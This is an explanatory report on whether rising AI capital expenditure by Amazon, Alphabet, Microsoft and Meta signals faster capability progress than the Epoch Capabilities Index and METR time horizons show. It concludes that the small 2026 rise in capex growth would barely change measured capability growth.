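# Does accelerating AI investment signal faster capability progress than capability measures show?

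## What does it mean for AI spending or AI capability to accelerate?

Developers train the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that can cost billions of dollars. More computing power has generally produced better models, so developers have spent more on it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) for the leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5.

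Some observers treat this money as a gauge of progress. They reason that if companies spend it faster and faster, the technology must also be improving faster and faster, whatever the test scores show. Checking this inference requires comparing dollars with test scores, and much of the confusion comes from the word "accelerate".

### Growth and acceleration

Suppose a company spends 100 in one year, 200 the next and 400 the year after. Each of those numbers is a level. Growth is the rate at which the level changes, which here is 100% a year. The yearly increases get bigger (100, then 200), so the line on an ordinary chart curves upward, but the growth rate stays the same because spending doubles each year.

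Now suppose the company spends 100, 200 and 500 in successive years. Its growth rises from 100% to 150%. In this report, acceleration means a rise in the rate of growth, so this spending accelerates. If the company instead spends 100, 200 and 350, it adds more money in the last year than in the year before, but its growth falls to 75%, so its spending decelerates. Something similar happened with AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is still very fast but slower than before.

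A logarithmic scale makes the distinction visible, because equal distances on it stand for equal multiples. The base-10 logarithms of 100, 200 and 400 are 2.00, 2.30 and 2.60, which lie on a straight line. For 100, 200 and 500 they are 2.00, 2.30 and 2.70, and the line bends up. In symbols, if S is spending, its growth rate is

$$g(t) = \frac{d \ln S}{dt}$$

and spending accelerates when g itself rises. People quote the same growth rate in several ways. Fivefold a year is one doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

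On the same dashboard, Epoch AI reports the growth of model capability as 14 points a year. It gives no multiple or doubling time because of how it builds the capability score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while: weak models all score near zero on it, and a few years or even months later strong models all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single number per model, so that models that never took the same tests can still stand on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current version. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

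$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score moves away from 50% as the model gets better or worse.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same climb takes about 13 points. A gain of 60 percentage points can therefore reflect a large or a modest improvement, depending on the benchmark, which is a good reason not to infer acceleration from raw scores.

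The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Overlaps in which benchmarks the models were tested on link the results despite the gaps. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any straight-line rise in capability over time is not built into the equation.

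Only the difference between C and D matters in the equation, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would change nothing. Neither would stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

This is why percentages make no sense on the ECI. The step from 130 to 150 looks like a gain of 15%, but if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 for the same two models, it would look like a gain of 67%. Growth rates require a meaningful zero, and the ECI's zero is arbitrary. Changing the zero doesn't affect points per year, so the ECI can be read on an ordinary linear axis, where steady progress is a straight line and acceleration makes the line steeper. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that the size of a slope means nothing by itself, and that only a change from an earlier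 slope indicates faster or slower progress.

Ho and colleagues test for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the frontier (the best score any model had reached by each date) and comparing the lines' slopes. On simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations on average when there was no acceleration, so a positive result is only a reason to look harder. Epoch AI means this kind of change in slope when it reports, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a 90% acceleration in April 2024.

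### Why a straight line can sit beside an exponential

A chart of AI spending that rises exponentially and a chart of the ECI that rises steadily can describe the same history. The ECI behaves like a logarithm, since each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Ho and colleagues also find that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by a constant factor every year adds about the same number of points each year.

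With invented numbers, say that every doubling of spending adds ten points. Spending of 100, 200 and 400 then gives scores of 130, 140 and 150, a perfectly straight line. Spending of 100, 200 and 500 gives 130, 140 and about 153. Accelerating spending should therefore bend the ECI line, all else equal, but the bend is gentle and easy to lose in noise. (All else is not equal. Chips get cheaper for what they do and training methods improve, so dollars and capability do not move in lockstep.)

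The fair comparison is between the logarithm of spending and the plain ECI. A chart of raw dollars against ECI points will show spending outpacing capability even when neither has accelerated.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The other widely used measure has a more tangible unit, the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it to measure how long a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related work, from choices that take about a second to projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's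 estimate where no human time exists.

AI agents (models with software that lets them run commands and use tools) then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each agent the researchers fitted a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers to estimate. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

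The same curve gives horizons for stricter standards. The 80% horizon is

$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so with β at 1, a two-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to half an hour at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

The equation is nearly the same as the one behind the ECI, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks where it can, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores. A time horizon has a true zero, so it makes sense to compare horizons as multiples and plot them on a logarithmic scale. Progress is steady when the doubling time is constant and accelerates when the doubling time gets shorter. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

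The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability score with an R² of 0.85. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon.

| Measure | Steady growth | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, training compute | the same multiple every year | the yearly multiple rises |
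| Time horizon | a constant doubling time | the doubling time shortens |
| ECI | the same number of points every year | more points per year |

Because the time horizon is calculated from a fitted curve, it can fall even when a model's results improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment with results from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a measured horizon of 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The perfect record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

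The human times are noisy as well. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In the enlarged suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the horizons of all models together, so the trend's long-run slope is more reliable than any single point on it. The slope is less reliable for recent models, because noise in the task lengths probably inflates the horizons of the most capable models in particular. An error that raises only the newest points would look just like acceleration.

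### Could the bend be in the ruler?

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of extra capability. He calls the straight ECI line and the steeply rising time-horizon curve "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". Both depend on a choice that the data do not determine. The ECI assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from shift and stretch. Under a looser assumption, the scores can still rank models but can no longer measure the gaps between them.

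Lewis's best example is the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all of computing history up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd. Whether progress "is exponential" therefore depends on whether one plots minutes or their logarithm.

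Lewis is right about gradual curves, because rescaling the axis can straighten or bend them. A sudden change in slope is harder to explain this way. If true capability is a smooth function of the ECI, rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Rescaling can remove a sharp break only if the relationship between the measure and true capability changes abruptly at that point. Lewis thinks it might, because METR's suite joins separate sets of tasks end to end, and the benchmarks that feed the ECI changed in character around 2024. So a breakpoint is better evidence of acceleration than a gradual curve, provided it doesn't fall where one set of tests replaces another.

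Two hundred dollars is twice one hundred, so we can calculate a growth rate in dollars without a theory of intelligence. This is part of money's appeal as an alternative to benchmark scores. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* lists investment and willingness to pay among the alternatives, and Lewis concludes that economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary. But "money" covers several quite different measures.

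### Inputs, outputs and beliefs

Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centres and the chips in them. Capex and chip purchases are early inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so some of this year's money pays for computing power that no existing model has used. Companies can also use the same chips either to train new models or to run existing ones for customers.

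Revenue is an output, the amount customers pay for models that already exist, so it reflects usefulness in a way that capex cannot. Lewis points out that willingness to pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to the buyer, not how much more capable the model is. Revenue also depends on prices, sales effort and how quickly firms change their habits. News reports often quote a run rate, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a year. It can jump well before a full year's accounts do.

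Company valuations and bond yields reflect beliefs about the future, so either can move sharply without any change in what AI models can do. A share price depends on the profits investors expect years from now. Bond yields, the returns lenders get on their loans, should rise if people expect much faster economic growth, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save.

Capex is an input to AI development, but it also reflects what managers believe, because they order chips that they expect to pay off. At firms that develop their own models, those managers may have seen systems that the public has not. This is the most plausible way spending could reflect private information about capability.

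### Two questions in one

The claim that rising investment signals faster progress conflates two questions. One is whether acceleration appears in measures other than spending, such as the ECI, time horizons, the pace of releases or revenue. The other is whether spending contains information that the capability measures lack.

AI spending can accelerate when measured capability does not. If the ECI line got steeper just as spending growth picked up, the acceleration would already be visible in the ECI, and someone who followed it might learn nothing more from capex. If spending accelerated while the ECI line stayed straight, managers might know about better models that they had not yet released. But each further gain in capability might also have become more expensive, or the extra chips might be answering customers' queries. Capex would look the same in all of these cases. Spending growth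 adds information only if, given the same benchmark record, a different rate of spending growth would justify a different estimate of how fast AI is improving.

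## Is AI investment itself accelerating?

AI investment accelerated slightly in 2026 on the usual measure, the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. These four spend far more than any rival. With Oracle, a smaller cloud company, they accounted for 30% of all capex by S&P 500 companies in 2025, up from 13% in 2020, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Totals by year

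Charles Fitzgerald, who has tracked this spending for a decade on his blog Platformonomics, adds up the four companies' capex by calendar year. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its annual figures do not line up with the others. His *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives totals of $251 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025.

The best available figures for 2026 come from guidance, the forecasts that companies give their investors. After their October results, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Meta $135–145 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) both put the total at $720–740 billion. The retrospective has no 2023 total for Amazon, but its growth rates imply that the other three spent about $102 billion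 combined that year.

| Year | All four | Factor on previous year | Without Amazon | Factor on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | about $102bn | – |
| 2024 | $251bn | – | about $167bn | 1.65 |
| 2025 | $416bn | 1.66 | $282bn | 1.68 |
| 2026 (guidance) | $720–740bn | 1.73–1.78 | $500–520bn | 1.78–1.85 |

At the midpoint of the guidance, spending growth rises from 66% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, which shortens the doubling time from about 16 months to about 15. This acceleration is small compared with the growth itself.

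A much bigger acceleration came in 2024. In 2023, Microsoft raised its capex by 45%, but Meta and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, cut theirs, and Google's had been flat or falling. In 2024, Microsoft's capex grew 83%, Google's 63% and Meta's 40%, while AWS's doubled. On a logarithmic chart, the capex line bends sharply upward in 2024 and is nearly straight after that.

The small acceleration in 2026 also depends on Alphabet. At the midpoint of its guidance, Alphabet's growth factor rises from 1.74 in 2025 to 2.19 in 2026. Meta's rises from 1.84 to 1.94, Amazon's barely changes, and Microsoft's falls from 1.56 to 1.44. If Alphabet's spending grew at its 2025 rate again, it would be about $159 billion in 2026 instead of $200 billion, and the combined growth factor would be 1.66, the same as in 2025.

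The companies did not plan this acceleration at the start of the year. In January 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, their guidance totaled a little over $640 billion, including his own estimate for Microsoft. That would have been 1.54 times the 2025 total, so growth would have slowed. By July the figure had reached $720–745 billion.

### Quarter by quarter

The quarterly figures show a clearer trend. The four companies' capex grew 65% year over year in the last quarter of 2025 (Platformonomics, 2026) and 72% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Platformonomics' next count. Subtracting the known quarters from the totals gives growth of roughly 78% for the second quarter. In the third quarter, the companies spent over $210 billion, up 84%. Two of the figures behind that sum, Microsoft's $45.2 billion and Alphabet's $51.4 billion, match those in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*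 (Chittum, 2026).

The guidance implies that this run will end. The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter, 60–76% more than a year earlier. But Amazon's guidance looks too low. It had already spent roughly $180 billion, so the guidance leaves about $40 billion for the last quarter, half as much as it spent in the third. Amazon may well spend more, in which case growth in 2026 would be somewhat higher than the table shows.

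### Leases can change the growth rate

Because the acceleration is so small, accounting choices matter. A company can buy a data centre or lease one. Finance leases, which resemble purchases on credit, usually count as capex, while operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent, do not.

The companies also count finance leases differently. Microsoft adds the full value of a lease to capex on the day the lease starts, according to its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Meta adds only the principal it repays each quarter. Alphabet does not use finance leases.

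A few large leases can therefore distort a quarter. Microsoft's capex of $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 included $7.4 billion of finance leases. A year earlier, according to Converge Digest, its capex was $34.9 billion, of which $11.1 billion came from new leases on data centres. Capex grew 30% with the leases included and 59% without them.

The combined figure also depends on how leases are treated. An article on the German stock-market site Aktiencheck, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at a little over $200 billion, more than double the level of a year earlier. For Microsoft, it uses cash paid for property and equipment, which excludes new finance leases. Growth for the same quarter can therefore be 84% or more than 100%, a difference larger than the entire rise in growth between 2025 and 2026.

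On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that it would assume its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building that lasts 15 years, so accountants treat it much like a purchase. If the building lasts 25 years, they treat the same lease more like rent. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore count as operating leases, which are not included in capex. The company set its 2026 guidance at about $175 billion to reflect this and said that its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

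Other arrangements keep AI spending out of capex too. Meta owns only 20% of the companies building its new data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Fitzgerald expects the data centres to cost $41 billion, and Meta will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has been renting computing power from other cloud providers because it cannot build its own fast enough, according to a July note from S&P Global (2026). If these arrangements are becoming more common, capex understates the acceleration.

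### Spending on things other than AI

Amazon's capex pays for warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites as well as data centres. AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion total in 2025, and most of the remaining $38 billion had little to do with data centres.

This matters for the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon's spending outside AWS jumped from about $11 billion to about $28 billion in a year. If we count only AWS and leave out the rest of Amazon, the four companies' growth falls from 84% to 76%. The same adjustment raises growth for the whole of 2025 from 66% to 71%. Much of the apparent acceleration disappears. (The adjustment is rough. Fitzgerald also says that AWS made up 73% of Amazon's capex in the quarter, but his dollar figures give 65%.)

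The other companies' totals also mix different kinds of spending. Google's data centres serve Search and YouTube as well as AI models and cloud customers. At the start of 2025, Meta told investors that most of its capex that year would go to its core business (Platformonomics, 2025).

A total that combines AI and other spending can accelerate even when AI spending does not. Suppose a company spends 100 a year on its older businesses, and its AI spending doubles each year, from 50 to 100 to 200. Its total spending goes from 150 to 200 to 300, so growth in the total rises from 33% to 50% because AI becomes a larger share of it. This probably explains some of the acceleration since 2023, although the companies' accounts do not allow a precise estimate.

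### Higher prices and late deliveries

Capex measures dollars spent, and the companies now pay more for some of the same equipment. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in July that higher component prices had added to the quarter's spending, and in October she singled out memory and storage.

It would not take much inflation to account for the 2026 acceleration. Growth by a factor of 1.75 instead of 1.66 amounts to about 6% more spending. If prices were flat in 2025 and then rose by 6% on average in 2026, the quantity of equipment that the companies bought would have grown no faster than before. (How much computing power the money buys is a separate question.)

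Prices have a similar effect on forecasts. TrendForce, a market research firm, raised its forecast for 2027 growth in cloud companies' capex from 50% to 60%. According to a machine-written news item, 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), the firm's main reasons were higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers demanding advance payment. None of these means that the companies will install more machines, and advance payments only move spending to an earlier date.

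Late deliveries move spending the other way. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because computing capacity it had ordered from other providers was late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* interprets the cut as a delay, which fits Microsoft's statement that the deliveries had moved into the first half of 2027. Restoring the $5 billion would raise the four-company total's 2026 growth factor by only about 0.01.

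### Forecasts for 2027

After their October results, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly", but neither gave a figure. Microsoft expects its spending to "accelerate" in the first half of the year, though in earnings calls this word can just mean that spending will go up. For Microsoft's spending to accelerate in the strict sense over all of 2027, it would have to grow faster than the 44% of 2026, to more than about $245 billion.

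Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027. That is 1.37 times the midpoint for 2026, so the doubling time would lengthen to more than two years. Other forecasts cover different groups of companies, so their growth factors can be compared but their dollar totals cannot. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports an estimate by Moody's, the credit-rating agency, for the four companies plus Oracle and CoreWeave. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives TrendForce's totals, which also include Oracle and four Chinese companies. The bank UBS estimates AI capex across the industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

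| Forecaster | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | four companies | $720–740bn | about $1tn | 1.37 |
| Moody's | six companies | over $800bn | over $1tn | about 1.25 |
| UBS | AI capex across the industry | $1tn | $1.4tn | 1.4 |
| TrendForce | nine companies | $957bn | over $1.5tn | 1.6 |

TrendForce's factor of 1.6 is also a slowdown, because it follows a factor of 2.06 in 2026. UBS expects a sharper slowdown in 2028, with investment of $1.5 trillion, only 7% more than in 2027.

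To keep growing at the 2026 rate, the four companies would have to spend about $1.28 trillion in 2027. The most optimistic estimate comes from Nvidia, which sells them many of their chips. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, predicted that the five largest cloud companies would spend about $1.3 trillion. That is close to the required amount, but it includes an extra company, and Nvidia has an interest in high expectations.

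The forecasts could be too low again. Guidance for 2026 rose by about 14% between January and October. If Fitzgerald's forecast of a trillion were also 14% too low, the growth factor for 2027 would be 1.56, still below the 2025 figure.

Funding may also become harder to find. Over the year to September 2026, the four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) fell by 70%, to $62 billion, and only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter. Further growth therefore depends more on borrowing. Moody's analysts warn that higher financing costs could eventually restrain spending, especially at the weaker companies. Oracle already expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

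### Announced, committed and spent money

Most of the largest numbers in the news are for non-binding plans or contracts that commit a company to pay over many years, not for capex. The money appears in capex only when the company buys the equipment or starts a finance lease.

Alphabet's future commitments are much larger than its current spending. At the end of September 2026, it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not started. It had spent $132 billion on capex so far that year. The purchase commitments equal more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate, but they cover energy and inventory as well as data centres. Moody's estimates that the four companies and Oracle had about $2.8 trillion of similar obligations in mid-2026, including about $1 trillion for data-centre leases that had not started.

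Companies also make commitments in large, irregular amounts, so growth in commitments is a poor guide to acceleration. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, committed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to a summary of the *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. By the following July, Microsoft's backlog of signed but undelivered business had grown 84% in a year, to $678 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. OpenAI's actual payments are much smaller than its commitment. An analyst on Microsoft's October 2026 call put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's quarterly revenue at 11%, or about $10 billion. At that pace, OpenAI would need about six years to spend $250 billion.

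AI laboratories spend much of the money they raise from investors on computing power from cloud companies, which in turn buy chips and data centres. A total that includes private funding rounds, the laboratories' cloud contracts and the cloud companies' capex may therefore count the same dollar three times. Funding rounds are also irregular, and a laboratory that raises a large sum one year and nothing the next has not necessarily changed how fast it spends.

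Even planned capex can change. In July Hood told analysts that Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, which have relatively short lead times, if demand changed. Two-thirds of Microsoft's capex goes on short-lived equipment, mostly processors.

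## How much faster should capability grow when spending grows faster?

Faster growth in spending should speed up capability growth only slightly. On published estimates of how capability depends on computing power, the rise in capex growth in 2026 would add about a third of a point a year to the growth of the ECI, which has been rising by 14 points a year. The effect is small mainly because capability rises with the logarithm of computing power. It is also uncertain, because most of the money is not spent on training runs for leading models, and spending on those runs can grow at a very different rate from the total.

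### Buildings and chips

Cloud companies put some of their AI spending into land, buildings, power and cooling, and much of the rest into chips. The buildings take longest, typically two years for a gigawatt-scale site, though Epoch AI found a range of 1 to 3.6 years among the sites it tracks. The one-year figure is a projection by Elon Musk's xAI for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates the dates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and by default assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation.

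Chips come into use sooner, though not immediately. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. When sales grow this fast, even short delays leave a large share of chips unused. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. If chips come into use one quarter after their sale, the equivalent of only 16 million H100s was running, and if the delay is two quarters, only 12 million. So 20–40% of the AI computing power sold by then may not have been in use yet.

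A dollar also buys more computing power each year. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use manufacturers' stated peak speeds, and practical gains can differ. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

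The same data show that capex tracks chip spending only loosely. The quarterly figures add up to worldwide AI chip sales of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Chip spending tripled in 2024 but grew by only 63% in 2025. The combined capex of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft grew by about two-thirds each year, so capex alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

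Better chips made up for much of it. Multiplying those sums by performance per dollar shows that buyers got about 3.8 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2023, and 3.1 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold growth a year is lower because it leaves out the boom of 2023 and includes part of 2026. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

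### From chips to a finished model

The developers of the leading models use only part of this computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. Other companies use the rest to run smaller language models, generate images and video, or choose which posts and advertisements people see.

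A developer then must divide its share between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing power to serve customers and $5 billion, or 74% of the total, on research and development. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Anthropic, which develops Claude, instead shifted its computing spending toward training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that these uses made up at least 52% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Anthropic says that demand exceeded its computing power, so the shift does not necessarily mean that customers wanted less.

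Even within research and development, only a minority of computing spending goes to training the models that customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. The final runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. For OpenAI, that was about 7 cents of every dollar it spent on computing of all kinds that year. The rest of OpenAI's research computing budget paid for experiments, training data generated by other models, and models it never released. This spending is still useful, because developers learn from experiments how to train the next model more efficiently.

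Training runs also lose computing power because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. For pretraining, the initial training of a model on large amounts of data, Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed. They assume a lower percentage for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

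The last steps, training and releasing a model, take months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run lasted 90 to 165 days and probably ended in September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Denain and Wu generally match a company's research spending to the models it releases one quarter later. A chip might therefore contribute to a released model about a year after its sale, while money spent on starting a new site could take three years to do so.

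A different pattern appears in the growth rates. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than the growth in chip sales. OpenAI's own computing power has grown faster still. In general, growth speeds up as the measure gets closer to the training run:

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
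|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four cloud companies | 2025 | 1.66 | 0.22 |
| Computing power of chips sold | since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2024 and 2025 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5 | 0.70 |

Capex growth and better chips together account for growth in training compute of about 2.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of two comes from leading developers taking a larger share of the world's chips, using more of them in a single run and training for longer. Consistent with this, training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, far faster than capex. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, but total capex is a poor guide to how fast spending on training runs is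 growing.

### The logarithmic model

The usual model combines the logarithmic effect of training compute with the effect of better methods, which let developers reach the same result with less compute. In the notation of the ECI:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \log_{10}(F \times S)$$

Here F is training compute and S is software efficiency. If S rises from 1 to 6, a model performs as well as one trained by the old methods with six times as much compute. The product F × S is called effective compute, and b is the gain in ECI points from a tenfold increase in either factor.

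Suppose that F grows by f orders of magnitude a year and S by s. Then t years later

$$\text{ECI}(t) = a + b \log_{10}(F_0 S_0) + b\,(f + s)\,t$$

The first two terms are constants, so the ECI is a straight line with slope b(f + s). It gets steeper only if f or s rises, or if each tenfold increase becomes worth more points.

Estimates by Ho and colleagues give a value for b. They studied three families of Meta's openly released LLaMA models. The four models in each family used the same training recipe but different amounts of compute, so differences in capability within a family mostly reflect compute rather than better methods. On the paper's capability scale, the average slope was 0.168 units per unit of the natural log of compute, or 0.39 units for a tenfold increase in compute.

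The paper's scale differs from that of the published index, but two models link them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the paper, and Epoch AI sets the same models at 130 and 150. One unit in the paper is therefore worth about 24 ECI points, and a tenfold increase in training compute is worth about 9. The three families give values between 7 and 11. (The conversion is approximate, since Epoch AI has added models and benchmarks since then.)

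Ho and colleagues also estimate that software efficiency improves about sixfold a year. With training compute growing fivefold, the model gives 6.4 points a year from compute and 7.2 from software. The total of 13.6 is close to the observed 14 because Ho and colleagues calculated the software figure from the progress that compute left unexplained, so the match is weak evidence for the model. The range for software is also wide, from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

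### What the 2026 rise in capex growth is worth

Suppose capex growth rises from a factor of 1.64 a year to 1.78. This slightly exaggerates the acceleration in 2026, when growth went from 1.66 to about 1.75 at the midpoint of the companies' guidance. We assume for now that chip performance per dollar keeps improving at the same rate and that a constant share of computing power goes into training runs.

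| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capex growth factor | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Chip performance per dollar, growth factor | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Growth factor of computing power bought | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Orders of magnitude per year | 0.388 | 0.424 |

Computing power grows about 9% faster when measured in orders of magnitude, an extra 0.036 orders of magnitude a year. At 9 ECI points per order of magnitude, this adds about 0.3 points a year, too little to detect in the ECI. At that rate, it would take about six years to gain an extra two points, the lead OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had over Claude Fable 5.1 in Epoch AI's September scores.

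Other reasonable inputs give similar answers. With the growth factors at the midpoint of the guidance, the gain is 6% instead of 9%. Capex is in current dollars, so strictly it should be paired with Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grows 45% a year before adjusting for inflation, but the gain is still 9%. Even if capex had started to double each year, computing power would grow only about a fifth faster.

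The effect would also arrive gradually, because developers train on all their working chips, not just the newest. If purchases have grown 2.44-fold a year for a long time and then grow 2.65-fold, the total stock of chips grows about 2.57-fold in the first year, which is only about 5% faster than before in orders of magnitude.

None of this comes close to doubling the pace of capability growth, which Ho and colleagues found had roughly doubled in April 2024. To go from 8 to 16 points a year through compute alone, developers would need to add an extra 0.87 orders of magnitude of training compute every year, so training compute would grow about 37-fold a year instead of fivefold. Even with b at 11, the top of the range, it would have to grow 27-fold.

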